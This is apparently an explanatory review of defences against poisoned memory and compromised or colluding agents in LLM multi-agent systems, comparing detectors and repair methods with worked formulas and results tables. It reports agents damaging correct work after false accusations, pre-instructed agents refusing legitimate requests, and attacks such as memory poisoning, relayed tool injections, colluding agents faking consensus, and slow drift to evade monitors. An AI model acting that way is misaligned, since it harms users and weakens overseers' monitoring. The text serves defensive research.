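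When an agent retrieves a memory, ExpGuard takes the larger of the two predicted risks. If that risk exceeds a threshold, a language model rewrites the memory and the predictor scores the new version. The agent receives the rewritten memory only if its score is below the threshold. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, ExpGuard withholds the memory.

The predictor found 69% to 76% of risky memories at a false positive rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 retrieved memories are risky, it would flag about 72 of them along with 90 harmless ones. Repairing flagged memories is sensible because the harmless ones may keep their useful content when rewritten.

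Chen and colleagues then ran three attacks on each of three benchmarks. The ranges below cover the nine combinations. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the attacker achieved its goal.

| Defence | ASR | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45–72% | 19–44% |
| PIGuard | 17–64% | 26–64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reviewing and rewriting memories | 15–39% | 45–68% |
| A-MemGuard | 11–29% | 54–65% |
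| ExpGuard | 9–27% | 60–71% |

ExpGuard had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and completed the most tasks in all nine combinations. Its lead over A-MemGuard was often small. In one test with forged experiences, ASR was 8.8% with ExpGuard and 10.9% with A-MemGuard, compared with 67.9% without a defence.

The threshold matters as much here as it did for the hospital agents. At 0, ExpGuard withheld every memory, so no attack succeeded, but the agents finished only 11% to 13% of their tasks. At 0.99, ASR rose back to between 57% and 69%. The threshold at which agents completed the most tasks differed by benchmark, ranging from 0.076 to 0.093. An operator would need representative tasks and some realistic attacks to choose a threshold for a new system. Chen and colleagues tested single agents. ExpGuard also acts only when an agent explicitly retrieves a memory, so a system that inserts shared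 notes directly into every prompt would need another check.

### A guarantee for signed memories

None of the defences so far guarantees protection against untried attacks. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that a fixed filter reading only the content of memories can't guarantee it, because an attacker can write fluent, relevant text that passes the filter. SMSR uses signatures and random sampling instead.

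In one defence, a trusted server signs each memory that an agent saves through the normal route. The signature is a code that depends on the text, the session, the time and a secret key, and it is practically impossible to forge without the key. At retrieval, the system discards any memory without a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without a defence and never with signatures.

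Signatures don't stop an attacker who uses the system normally, because the server signs that attacker's memories too. They presumably wouldn't stop an infected agent from saving a false conclusion either. For these cases, SMSR retrieves a pool of $m$ signed memories, draws $k$ of them at random and has the agent answer from those alone. It repeats this $n$ times. A language model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

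If $t$ memories in the pool are poisoned, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}$$

In the worst case, every draw that includes a poisoned memory yields a malicious answer. The chance that at least half of the $n$ answers are malicious is then at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-p)^i \, p^{\,n-i}$$

With one poisoned memory in a pool of 20 and five memories per draw, $p$ is 0.75. The attacker needs at least three bad draws out of five, which has a probability of 10.4%. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of poisoned memories grows or the pool shrinks. The smaller pools in the table hold ten genuine memories plus the poisoned ones.

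| Poisoned memories | Limit, pool of 20 | Limit, small pool | Measured, small pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

An operator who wants the 10.4% limit must therefore ensure that no more than one poisoned memory enters the pool for any question. This is hard to guarantee if users or agents can write as many memories as they like. Sharma suggests checking for duplicates when a memory is written, but an attacker can reword the same claim. Random sampling also reduced the agent's accuracy on clean questions from 90% to 85%.

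The guarantee also depends on the judge. Each test question came with a correct answer and a malicious one, and without these a judge could hardly tell which answers about a fictional company were malicious. A deployed system has no such answer key, and if its judge could recognise malicious answers, the system could just reject them. In a small test that counted identical answers instead of using a judge, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, because the false answers all matched while the honest ones varied in wording.

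The formula also leaves out ties. It covers cases in which at least three of five labels are malicious, but the system picks the most common of three possible labels, so two malicious labels could tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. When Sharma planted reworded versions of the false claim, the measured rates were 1.6 to 1.9 points above the limits for small pools. That is within sampling error, though ties might also have contributed.

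Sharma compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which had a lower ASR of 3.8%. Whenever the model's answers with and without memory conflicted, that version used the one without memory. It therefore blocked most false claims about the fictional company but, like TrustRAG, would probably discard many true ones too.

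## Detecting compromised agents from their messages

Memory defences act on what agents save, but a compromised agent can mislead the others in live discussion without anyone saving anything. Other defences therefore analyse the messages to try to identify the agents spreading an attack. Most of these detectors use the whole conversation, because a message that seems reasonable alone may stand out beside what the other agents wrote.

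### How a graph neural network reads a conversation

The detector first turns each agent's messages into an embedding, the same kind of vector that a retriever uses to match passages to a query. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector $h_i$ using the vectors of the agents that write to it:

$$h_i' = \text{COMB}\left(h_i,\ \text{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j, e_{ij}) : C_j \text{ sends to } C_i\}\right)$$

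Here $e_{ij}$ is an embedding of the messages that agent $j$ has sent to agent $i$. The function $\psi$ adjusts the sender's vector based on those messages, AGGR merges the adjusted vectors from all the senders, and COMB merges the result with agent $i$'s own vector. The network learns the details of these steps from examples.

Suppose four agents form a star with agent 1 at the centre, and agent 4 is compromised. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but here each agent has only two. One measures how strongly its messages support a false answer, and the other measures how much pressure they put on the other agents to agree. The update ignores $e_{ij}$ and averages an agent's own vector with the mean of its senders' vectors. A classifier then adds the agent's two updated numbers, multiplies the sum by 10, subtracts 8 and converts the result $x$ into a probability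 with the formula $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| Agent | Own vector | Mean of senders | After one update | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (centre) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.3) | 12% |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.2) | 1% |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.15) | 2% |
| 4 (compromised) | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.55) | 92% |

Agent 1 looks slightly suspicious because it receives messages from agent 4. A second update would spread agent 4's influence to agents 2 and 3, which receive nothing from it directly. It would also move agent 4 to about (0.4, 0.43), closer to the other agents. Plain averaging shrinks the differences between agents that a detector needs, so several of the methods below keep an agent's own messages separate or add them back in.

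### Training on labelled attacks

G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, runs at the end of every round. It embeds what each agent has written so far and the messages on each channel, then passes both sets of embeddings to a graph neural network, which outputs the probability that each agent is under attack. The system then cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags.

To train the detector, the researchers recorded conversations in which they knew the attackers. Each agent has a label $y$, which is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for any other, and training reduces the loss

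$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

averaged over agents and rounds. If an attacked agent gets a probability of 0.92, its loss is only 0.08. If it gets 0.12, the loss is 2.1, so confident mistakes have the most effect on training. All the training conversations came from agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

Later papers reuse the test design, which has three kinds of attack:

- **Prompt attacks.** The attackers argue for wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense) and MMLU (academic subjects). On problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), they reject whatever the others say.
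- **Tool attacks.** A compromised agent finds a malicious instruction in a tool's reply and relays it to the group. The cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of such replies, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that had failed against GPT-4o-mini.
- **Memory attacks.** A compromised agent argues from false passages in its memory.

The researchers ran these attacks on 100 combinations of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3), four network structures (chains, trees, stars and random graphs) and five question sets. They report attack success rates (ASR) at the agent level.

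### How far attacks spread

The tests without a defence also measure how quickly an attack spreads. The table gives the ASR before discussion (round 0) and after each round, with the result under G-Safeguard in the last column.

| Attack, model and topology | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, DeepSeek-V3, random | 24% | 47% | 70% | 76% | 32% |
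| Common sense, GPT-4o-mini, chain | 29% | 38% | 44% | 46% | 28% |
| Academic, GPT-4o, tree | 11% | 13% | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o, star | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Tool, GPT-4o-mini, tree | 4% | 29% | 43% | 48% | 4% |
| Tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 6% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Memory, Llama 3.1 70B, star | 9% | 34% | 43% | 51% | 20% |

How far an attack spreads depends heavily on the subject and the model. On arithmetic, discussion often did more good than harm, perhaps because agents can check calculations themselves. DeepSeek-V3 agents were much easier to mislead on common-sense questions than GPT-4o agents, whose attack success rate in the same random topology rose from 20% to 44%. The tool attacks show the effect of interaction most clearly, because they succeeded against nearly half the agents in the tree after three rounds, in cases that GPT-4o-mini had resisted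 alone.

In most of these settings, G-Safeguard kept the ASR near its starting level. It therefore prevents most of the spread but does little about errors already present before the discussion. On common-sense questions, it lowered the final ASR on average by 18 percentage points in chains and trees and by 25 in stars and random graphs, where attacks had spread further.

The detector also worked on groups much larger than the eight agents it was trained on. With 65 agents, it cut the ASR after three rounds from 50.77% to 11.54%. With 20 agents the ASR fell from 26% to zero, and with 80 it fell from 23% to 2%. Almost 10% of agents in the 65-agent group were wrong at round 0, compared with less than 1% in the other large groups, so there was more spread to prevent.

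The clearest failure was on tool attacks against Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the ASR was higher with the defence in all four topologies:

| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Tree | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Star | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Random | 17.5% | 24.2% |

Wang and colleagues do not explain this. A detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's writing may have mistaken some of Claude's honest agents for attackers, and cutting them off may have removed the messages that would have discouraged the others. The samples also seem small. The percentages fit about 120 agents per setting, which would make the rise in the chain ten agents. Chance could explain one such rise, but it explains four less convincingly. The results for DeepSeek-V3 on tool attacks in a chain are unclear, because the paper's main results show no change and its appendix shows a rise from 43% to 51%.

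### Learning normal behaviour

A detector trained on labelled attacks may miss an unfamiliar kind. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above guessing. When it was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, it scored at least 0.94 on the same questions. Their own detector, which learns only from normal conversations, scored 0.73 to 0.79 on the memory attacks.

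BlindGuard describes each agent with three vectors: one for its own message, one for the average of its neighbours' messages and one for the average of the whole group's. In the four-agent example, agent 4's vectors would be (0.8, 0.9) for its own message, (0.2, 0.2) for its neighbour's and (0.35, 0.35) for the group, so averaging could not hide the difference between its message and the others. A small neural network compresses the three vectors into one, $z_i$.

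The training data contain no attacks, so BlindGuard makes artificial ones. It takes the embedding $x_i$ of a normal message and pushes it in a random direction:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \|x_i\| \frac{\epsilon_i}{\|\epsilon_i\|}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The network then learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to the group:

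$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Random noise only roughly imitates a fluent, persuasive lie, and BlindGuard's results are correspondingly mixed. Across 24 combinations of attack and topology with GPT-4o-mini, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and exceeded 0.80 in 11 of them. It did worst on arithmetic.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a single embedding per message obscures malicious content, which may be only a few words in an otherwise normal reply. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore embeds each token as well as each message. It averages all the agents' vectors to represent the conversation's theme, then measures how far each message and token lies from it. They train the network to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than that of a randomly chosen one.

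Combining the two levels takes some care. A few striking words from an attacker can pull the token-level theme towards the attack, which makes honest agents look like the outliers. XG-Guard therefore calculates

$$s_i = a_i + \text{Cov}(a,b)\, b_i$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's message-level score, $b_i$ is its token-level score and both are on a common scale. If $a_i = 1.2$, $b_i = 2.0$ and the covariance is 0.5, the total is 2.2. If the two levels rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and the formula reverses the effect of the token scores.

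This adjustment greatly improved the detection of tool attacks in a tree of agents. XG-Guard's AUC was close to 1.00 with the adjustment, but fell to 0.48 when Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two levels. Removing the token scores lowered it to 0.91.

Token scores also give an operator some idea of why the detector flagged an agent. In the examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases that pressed others to accept a claim or asked for personal details. It also sometimes highlighted punctuation, because a comma's embedding reflects the words around it. An operator can therefore use the highlighting to decide where to look, but still has to read the message.

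Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for a star network, giving the AUC first and then the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, common sense | 47% | 1.00 / 18% | 0.84 / 23% | 0.91 / 21% |
| Prompt, academic | 41% | 0.99 / 18% | 0.83 / 26% | 0.93 / 22% |
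| Prompt, arithmetic | 15% | 0.99 / 7% | 0.71 / 10% | 0.97 / 12% |
| Tool | 39% | 1.00 / 6% | 0.94 / 9% | 0.99 / 5% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 24% | 1.00 / 6% | 0.87 / 10% | 0.99 / 2% |
| Memory, common sense | 26% | 0.95 / 3% | 0.75 / 12% | 0.96 / 1% |

XG-Guard performs almost as well as G-Safeguard without needing labelled attacks. It is weakest on common-sense and academic questions, probably because an agent that argues for the wrong option is still on topic. Better detection doesn't always mean fewer wrong agents. On arithmetic, XG-Guard had a much higher AUC than BlindGuard but a slightly higher attack success rate.

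These ASR figures assume that the operator knows how many agents are compromised, which would rarely be true in practice. Every BlindGuard test had exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. XG-Guard used the same rule. In a group of eight, a detector that found only two of the three attackers would therefore also flag one of the five harmless agents, a false positive rate of 20%. If there were no attackers, it would flag three harmless agents. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers needs a score threshold instead. AUC doesn't depend on the number of agents flagged, so it is the safer basis for comparing these detectors.

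Like A-MemGuard, both methods treat difference from the rest as a sign of attack. They therefore depend on most agents being honest, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, and could give a high score to the only agent with the right answer.

### Following a conversation over time

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time to the graph. Each agent has a separate node for every round, and edges run from one round to the next. A graph neural network processes each round, and a second network combines the rounds into a compressed summary. The system then tries to reconstruct the embeddings of the latest messages and the channels between agents from this summary. Ordinary behaviour should be easy to reconstruct, so the system treats a large error as a sign of abnormal behaviour. If the embedding of agent 4's message is (0.8, 0.9) and the system reconstructs it as (0.4, 0.5), the squared error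 is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$.

GUARDIAN needs no separate training set, because it learns from earlier rounds of the conversation it protects. After each round it removes the agent with the highest score. In one example with four agents, it removed the attacker first and then an honest agent that had made a mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer. But the first round gives it only four messages to learn from, and because it removes an agent every round, it could also remove a sound one.

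Most of the tests used four agents. The researchers either corrupted one agent or altered messages in transit, and measured the accuracy of the final answer. The table shows results with GPT-4o for GUARDIAN and for two collaboration frameworks with no added defence.

| Attack and question set | Debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent corrupted, academic | 70.2% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
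| One agent corrupted, mathematics | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| One agent corrupted, fact-checking | 22.2% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| Messages altered, academic | 78.2% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Messages altered, mathematics | 51.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| Messages altered, fact-checking | 23.5% | 36.5% | 38.6% |

GUARDIAN improves greatly on plain debate but beats DyLAN by only 1.4 to 2.5 points. Zhou, Wang and Yang ran the test three times on 100 questions from each set, so the lead amounts to one to three questions per run. Most of the improvement over debate may come from organising the group better, and little from detecting attacks.

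The value of using history from earlier rounds is also uncertain. In a test of how ordinary mistakes spread on mathematics problems, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy with history fell from 55% with three agents to 46% with seven. Accuracy rose from 50% to 53% in a version that used only the current round.

### A language model as reviewer

All of these detectors reduce a conversation to numbers and look for patterns. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to read the interaction graph, which includes tools as well as agents. The graph's edges record messages, tool calls and the reasoning behind them. The system first maps which interactions the design allows, then records what happens as the agents work.

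The reviewer checks whether an agent or tool is acting outside its role, whether a message changes the task without authority, and whether steps that each look harmless together form an attack. For example, it could detect that an email assistant has called a tool it has no permission to use. An embedding-based detector might miss this if the assistant's message was worded normally. The reviewer can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent concerned.

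The difficulty of reviewing messages depends on the topology. When agents always act in the same order, a fault usually lies with the latest agent or the one before it. With a central orchestrator, the path changes from task to task, so the reviewer must also judge whether the orchestrator's plan made sense. When agents share a written record, the reviewer must also account for poisoned memory that takes effect later.

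He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent in two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One, and left larger benchmarks for later work. Its accuracy therefore can't be compared with G-Safeguard's or XG-Guard's. He and colleagues also assume that nobody can compromise the reviewer, which is a strong assumption because the reviewer is a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agents. Pan and colleagues similarly object that defences that add more language models give attackers more to attack.

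### Agents that collude

Compromised agents can do more harm if they work together. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of collusion. In false consensus, the attackers endorse one another to make a wrong answer seem widely accepted. In targeted suppression, they discredit one honest agent. In group exclusion, they reject everything outsiders propose.

The tests used five agents, two of them attackers, on academic questions, arithmetic and programming. Here ASR is the share of tasks on which the whole system chose the wrong answer. The table gives the average over five question sets for the most effective attack of each kind.

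| Model | Attackers acting separately | Attackers colluding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.4% | 54.4% |

Collusion is a problem for detectors that look for outliers, because agents that back one another up no longer look isolated. GroupGuard looks at the relationships instead. An auditing agent labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information, and builds a graph from the labels. For a suspected group $C$, the score for false consensus is

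$$S(C) = \alpha L(C) + (1-\alpha) A(C)$$

where $L$ is the average strength of support within the group, $A$ is the average strength of its challenges to outsiders, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose two of five agents support each other with a strength of 0.8, and both challenge the same outsider with a strength of 0.9. Then $L$ is 0.8. There are six possible challenges, from two members to three outsiders, and only two occur, so $A$ is $1.8/6 = 0.3$ and the score is 0.55. For group exclusion, GroupGuard replaces $A$ with the share of outsiders that the group has challenged. To detect targeted suppression, it looks for an agent that receives unusually many challenges from a few sources and is quickly losing support.

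Honest agents that agree for good reasons could also score highly, so GroupGuard also asks suspected agents multiple-choice questions about how they would handle a disagreement. The questions were selected because honest and colluding agents answered them differently in simulations. With DeepSeek-V3.1, adding these questions raised detection accuracy for false consensus from 63.4% to 83.2%. An attacker who recognised the test could presumably choose the cooperative answers.

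GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the model and type of collusion. G-Safeguard did almost as well, even though it isn't designed to target collusion. GroupGuard scored between 0.9 percentage points lower and 2.4 points higher than G-Safeguard, and with 500 questions per comparison, these differences could easily be due to chance. GroupGuard's practical advantage is that it needs no training on labelled attacks.

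Honest critics also challenge other agents, so they can be flagged by mistake. In false-consensus attacks, GroupGuard detected 86% to 91% of the colluders, but 17% to 22% of the agents it flagged were honest. On programming tasks under targeted suppression, that share was closer to 30%.

Tao and colleagues also report that the defence restored accuracy in groups of 20 agents from 53–58% to 83–88%. However, the three accuracy figures with the defence exactly match the average detection accuracies for DeepSeek-V3.1 in groups of five, so one set may be a copying error.

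### Attacks that change over time

A detector may also become less accurate after deployment, because attackers try new methods and honest agents begin to write differently as they gain new tools and tasks. In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both changes over 100 rounds of deployment. The first 30 rounds were stable. In the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour shifted. The last 30 introduced four categories of attack that no detector had encountered.

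OpenEvoShield updates its model of attacks quickly and its model of normal behaviour slowly, with maximum rates that differ by a factor of ten. The centre of normal behaviour, $\mu$, moves a little towards each new conversation $z$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{old}} + \alpha z$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, the centre moves only 1% of the way towards a single strange conversation. The system treats a conversation as normal if it falls within a boundary containing 95% of past normal ones. Three classifiers learn to recognise current attacks, with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most for recognising old ones. A final component labels a conversation "unknown" if it doesn't resemble any familiar attack.

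The table shows agent-level ASR for prompt attacks on common-sense questions, and the share of unseen attacks detected in the final phase across all attack types.

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 | Unseen attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% | 0% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 3.5% |
| GUARDIAN | 26.2% | 44.5% | 58.3% | 4.8% |
| INFA-GUARD | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
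| INFA-GUARD, continually retrained | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 61.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from continual retraining, since retraining also helped INFA-GUARD considerably. Without the "unknown" label, detection of unseen attacks fell to zero. With it, detection ranged from 52% for attacks transferred from a different kind of task to 72% for a new kind of memory attack.

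OpenEvoShield's false positive rate in the final phase was 4.8%, and it rose to 14.5% when Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the boundary of normal behaviour. Even at 4.8%, a group of eight honest agents would have at least one false alarm in about a third of rounds if errors were independent.

The comparison with the fixed detectors is less fair than it appears. Zhang and colleagues took the stable-phase figures for G-Safeguard and INFA-GUARD from the INFA-GUARD paper. They also treated GUARDIAN as a detector that stops learning after training, although it was originally designed to keep learning during a conversation.

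A more serious limitation is that OpenEvoShield's classifiers learn from the correct label for each round. As with MAPLE-Guard's feedback, the benchmark supplies these labels. In a working system, someone would have to investigate and label conversations continually, and any delay would slow the adaptation that gives the method its advantage. An attacker might also change its behaviour slowly enough to shift what counts as normal. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

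## Blocking harmful messages and repairing affected agents

Once a detector has flagged an agent or a message, the system can cut the agent's outgoing channels (as G-Safeguard does), replace the agent, rewrite its message or ask for a new one. Some developers instead instruct every agent in advance to resist suspicious requests. Because detectors make mistakes, the best choice depends partly on what the group loses when it acts against an agent that was not compromised.

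### What a wrong response loses

The table gives the likely losses for each response.

| Response | If the agent was harmless | If the agent was central |
|---|---|---|
| Cut its outgoing channels | The others lose its evidence and objections | In a star, the outer agents lose contact with one another |
| Replace it | Its notes, role and tools may disappear | The replacement may not know the plan |
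| Rewrite its message | Correct details may disappear, or new errors may enter | Every agent receives the altered version |
| Ask for a new message | Usually little, but the agent may abandon a correct answer | The agents that depend on it have to wait |
| Instruct all agents in advance | Agents may refuse unusual but legitimate requests | A coordinator that refuses can stall the task |

Attacks on central agents also do the most damage. According to *Who's the Mole?* (2025), malicious agents did less harm to open-ended work such as programming when a central coordinator handed out the subtasks, unless the coordinator was compromised. In decentralised groups, accuracy on programming problems fell from 84% to 51% under one attack. In a star-shaped network, cutting off an outer agent therefore disrupts the task little but may not reduce the harm much, whereas cutting off the central agent can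 stop the attack but may also stop the task.

The same paper introduced AgentXposed, a detector with two responses. "Kick" removes the flagged agent, and "Guide" tries to steer it back to the task. Zhou and colleagues compared both with INFA-Guard, using agents running on GPT-4o-mini. On arithmetic, the share of agents giving wrong answers was 18.0% without a defence, 26.7% with Guide and 35.7% with Kick. Kick may have done worse than no defence because it expelled honest agents, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often that happened. On the other four tests, the results for Kick and Guide differed by at most seven percentage points.

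Before a system asks an agent to replace a harmful message, it must remove the original from the agent's memory. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that automatic retries often keep the failed attempt in memory, so the agent reads the same poisoned text again.

A sound agent may also treat the request as proof that it made a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct and a later message or file falsely blamed it for a problem. The agent couldn't check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 recent models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models often damaged their work after finding the evidence that supported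 it.

Simple precautions lowered the damage rate in tests on two of the models. Requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work lowered it from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed them lowered it to 11.9%. None of the accusations came from a security guard, so the rates may differ for accusations from a guard. Still, a guard would probably do better to ask for a fresh answer than to tell the agent that its last one was wrong.

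### How INFA-Guard treats infected agents

Infected agents keep repeating a false claim after the system cuts off the agent that misled them, and their neighbours may trust them because they were reliable before. Zhou and colleagues let attackers start the spread in one round, then compared defending against the attackers alone with defending against both attackers and infected agents. When infected agents remained, the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks.

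INFA-Guard distinguishes compromised agents from infected ones by how their messages change. Its graph neural network receives three vectors for each agent: the embedding of the latest message, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds. If a single number measured how strongly each message supports a false answer, a compromised agent might score 0.9 in each of three rounds, and an infected one 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Their latest scores are similar, but the latest change is 0 for the compromised agent and 0.6 for the infected one. The network then gives each agent two probabilities, $P_{atk}$ for being an attacker and $P_{inf}$ for being infected.

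The guard also uses the topology. An agent that caught a false claim from a message must have a neighbour that was spreading it, so training penalises the network for predicting an isolated infection. For agent $i$, the penalty is

$$P_{i,inf}\,\left(1-\max_j P_{j,atk}\right)^2\left(1-\max_j P_{j,inf}\right)^2$$

where $j$ runs over the agent's neighbours. If $P_{i,inf}$ is 0.8 and the highest probabilities among the neighbours are 0.1 for attack and 0.2 for infection, the penalty is $0.8 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8^2$, or about 0.41. If one neighbour's attack probability is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to about 0.005.

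INFA-Guard applies similar reasoning at run time. If an apparently infected agent has no flagged neighbour, is more than two steps from any known attacker and shows no clear rise in $P_{inf}$, the guard relabels it as harmless. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour. This rule assumes that false claims spread only through messages. If the agent picked up the claim from shared memory or a poisoned document, the guard could wrongly flag a neighbour.

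INFA-Guard replaces each compromised agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including its model, role, memory and tools. It leaves the channels between agents in place. It also keeps infected agents, but uses a language model to remove the false content from their messages. This makes sense because an infected agent's own instructions are sound, and it may recover once most of what it reads is correct.

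Replacing an affected agent with a copy of an unaffected one works best when the agents are nearly interchangeable. In a group of specialists, if a copy of the report writer replaced the only agent that has database access, no agent could query the database. Copies also add no independent evidence when the agents vote.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later retested INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard with the same agent model. The table gives the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds in random topologies. Each cell lists the results with no defence, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, in that order.

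| Attack | Zhou and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, common sense | 59.3 / 31.7 / 23.3% | 44.7 / 27.3 / 28.7% |
| Prompt, academic | 41.0 / 17.5 / 15.0% | 44.3 / 18.7 / 17.7% |
| Tool | 67.5 / 13.1 / 2.1% | 48.3 / 25.3 / 17.7% |
| Memory | 38.3 / 18.0 / 6.1% | 45.7 / 18.3 / 12.3% |

In the original memory test, the defence success rate (MDSR) rose from 63.3% without a defence to 83.3% with G-Safeguard and 96.7% with INFA-Guard. In the later tests, INFA-Guard still did better than G-Safeguard on tool and memory attacks, but by a smaller margin, and it did almost no better on the two sets of questions. When agents connected in a tree worked on mathematics problems, more of them were wrong with INFA-Guard (26.7%) than without a defence (23.3%).

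Part of INFA-Guard's original lead may also come from the model that rewrites messages. This model is instructed to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for it, while the agents ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard had no such model. INFA-Guard also needs labelled attacks for training and must observe at least one round of discussion before it can act.

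### Repairing the source and replaying what followed

Yan and colleagues designed PropGuard to correct errors at their source. It records every agent's messages, memory and tool results in each round, then uses a small language model to trace suspicious content back through the record. A second model decides which steps were harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. PropGuard repairs the earliest harmful steps and has the affected agents redo their later work in order.

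For example, agent 1 might read a false tool reply in the first round, and agents 2 and 3 might repeat it in the second. PropGuard would obtain a clean tool result, have agent 1 answer again and then have agents 2 and 3 work from its corrected answer. All three could keep contributing to the task.

The researchers also tested a version that kept the same detection steps but only pruned the harmful sources. This is the fairest available comparison of pruning and repair. In random topologies, replacing pruning with repair raised MDSR from 76.7% to 83.3% on common-sense questions, from 86.7% to 96.7% under tool attacks, and from 85.0% to 93.3% under memory attacks. The repair model was GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the agents, so a stronger model doesn't explain the gain. However, the percentages fit samples of 60 tasks, in which case repair saved only four to six more tasks than pruning in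 each test.

### Estimating a message's effect before delivery

All of these repairs begin after an agent has replied, and by then it may already have used a tool. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a message's effects before the system delivers it. It represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector, and attaches an embedding of the undelivered message to the recipient's vector. A graph neural network then passes this information along the channels between agents, simulating one round of discussion in each of its two layers without any agent reading the message.

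A decoder trained only on clean runs then tries to reconstruct the simulated states, and a large error is a warning sign, as in GUARDIAN. SAIGuard calculates an error for each agent and another for the whole system, and treats the message as suspicious if either kind exceeds its threshold. Both thresholds use the formula

$$\tau = \text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the clean-run errors from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve.

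Suppose five clean runs produced errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10. The median is 2. The distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 8, and their median is 1. The threshold is therefore $2 + 3 \times 1.4826 \times 1$, or about 6.45, and a new message with an error of 7 would be suspicious. Using medians stops one odd run from making the guard too lenient. The more familiar rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, would set the threshold at about 13.4, because the error of 10 inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

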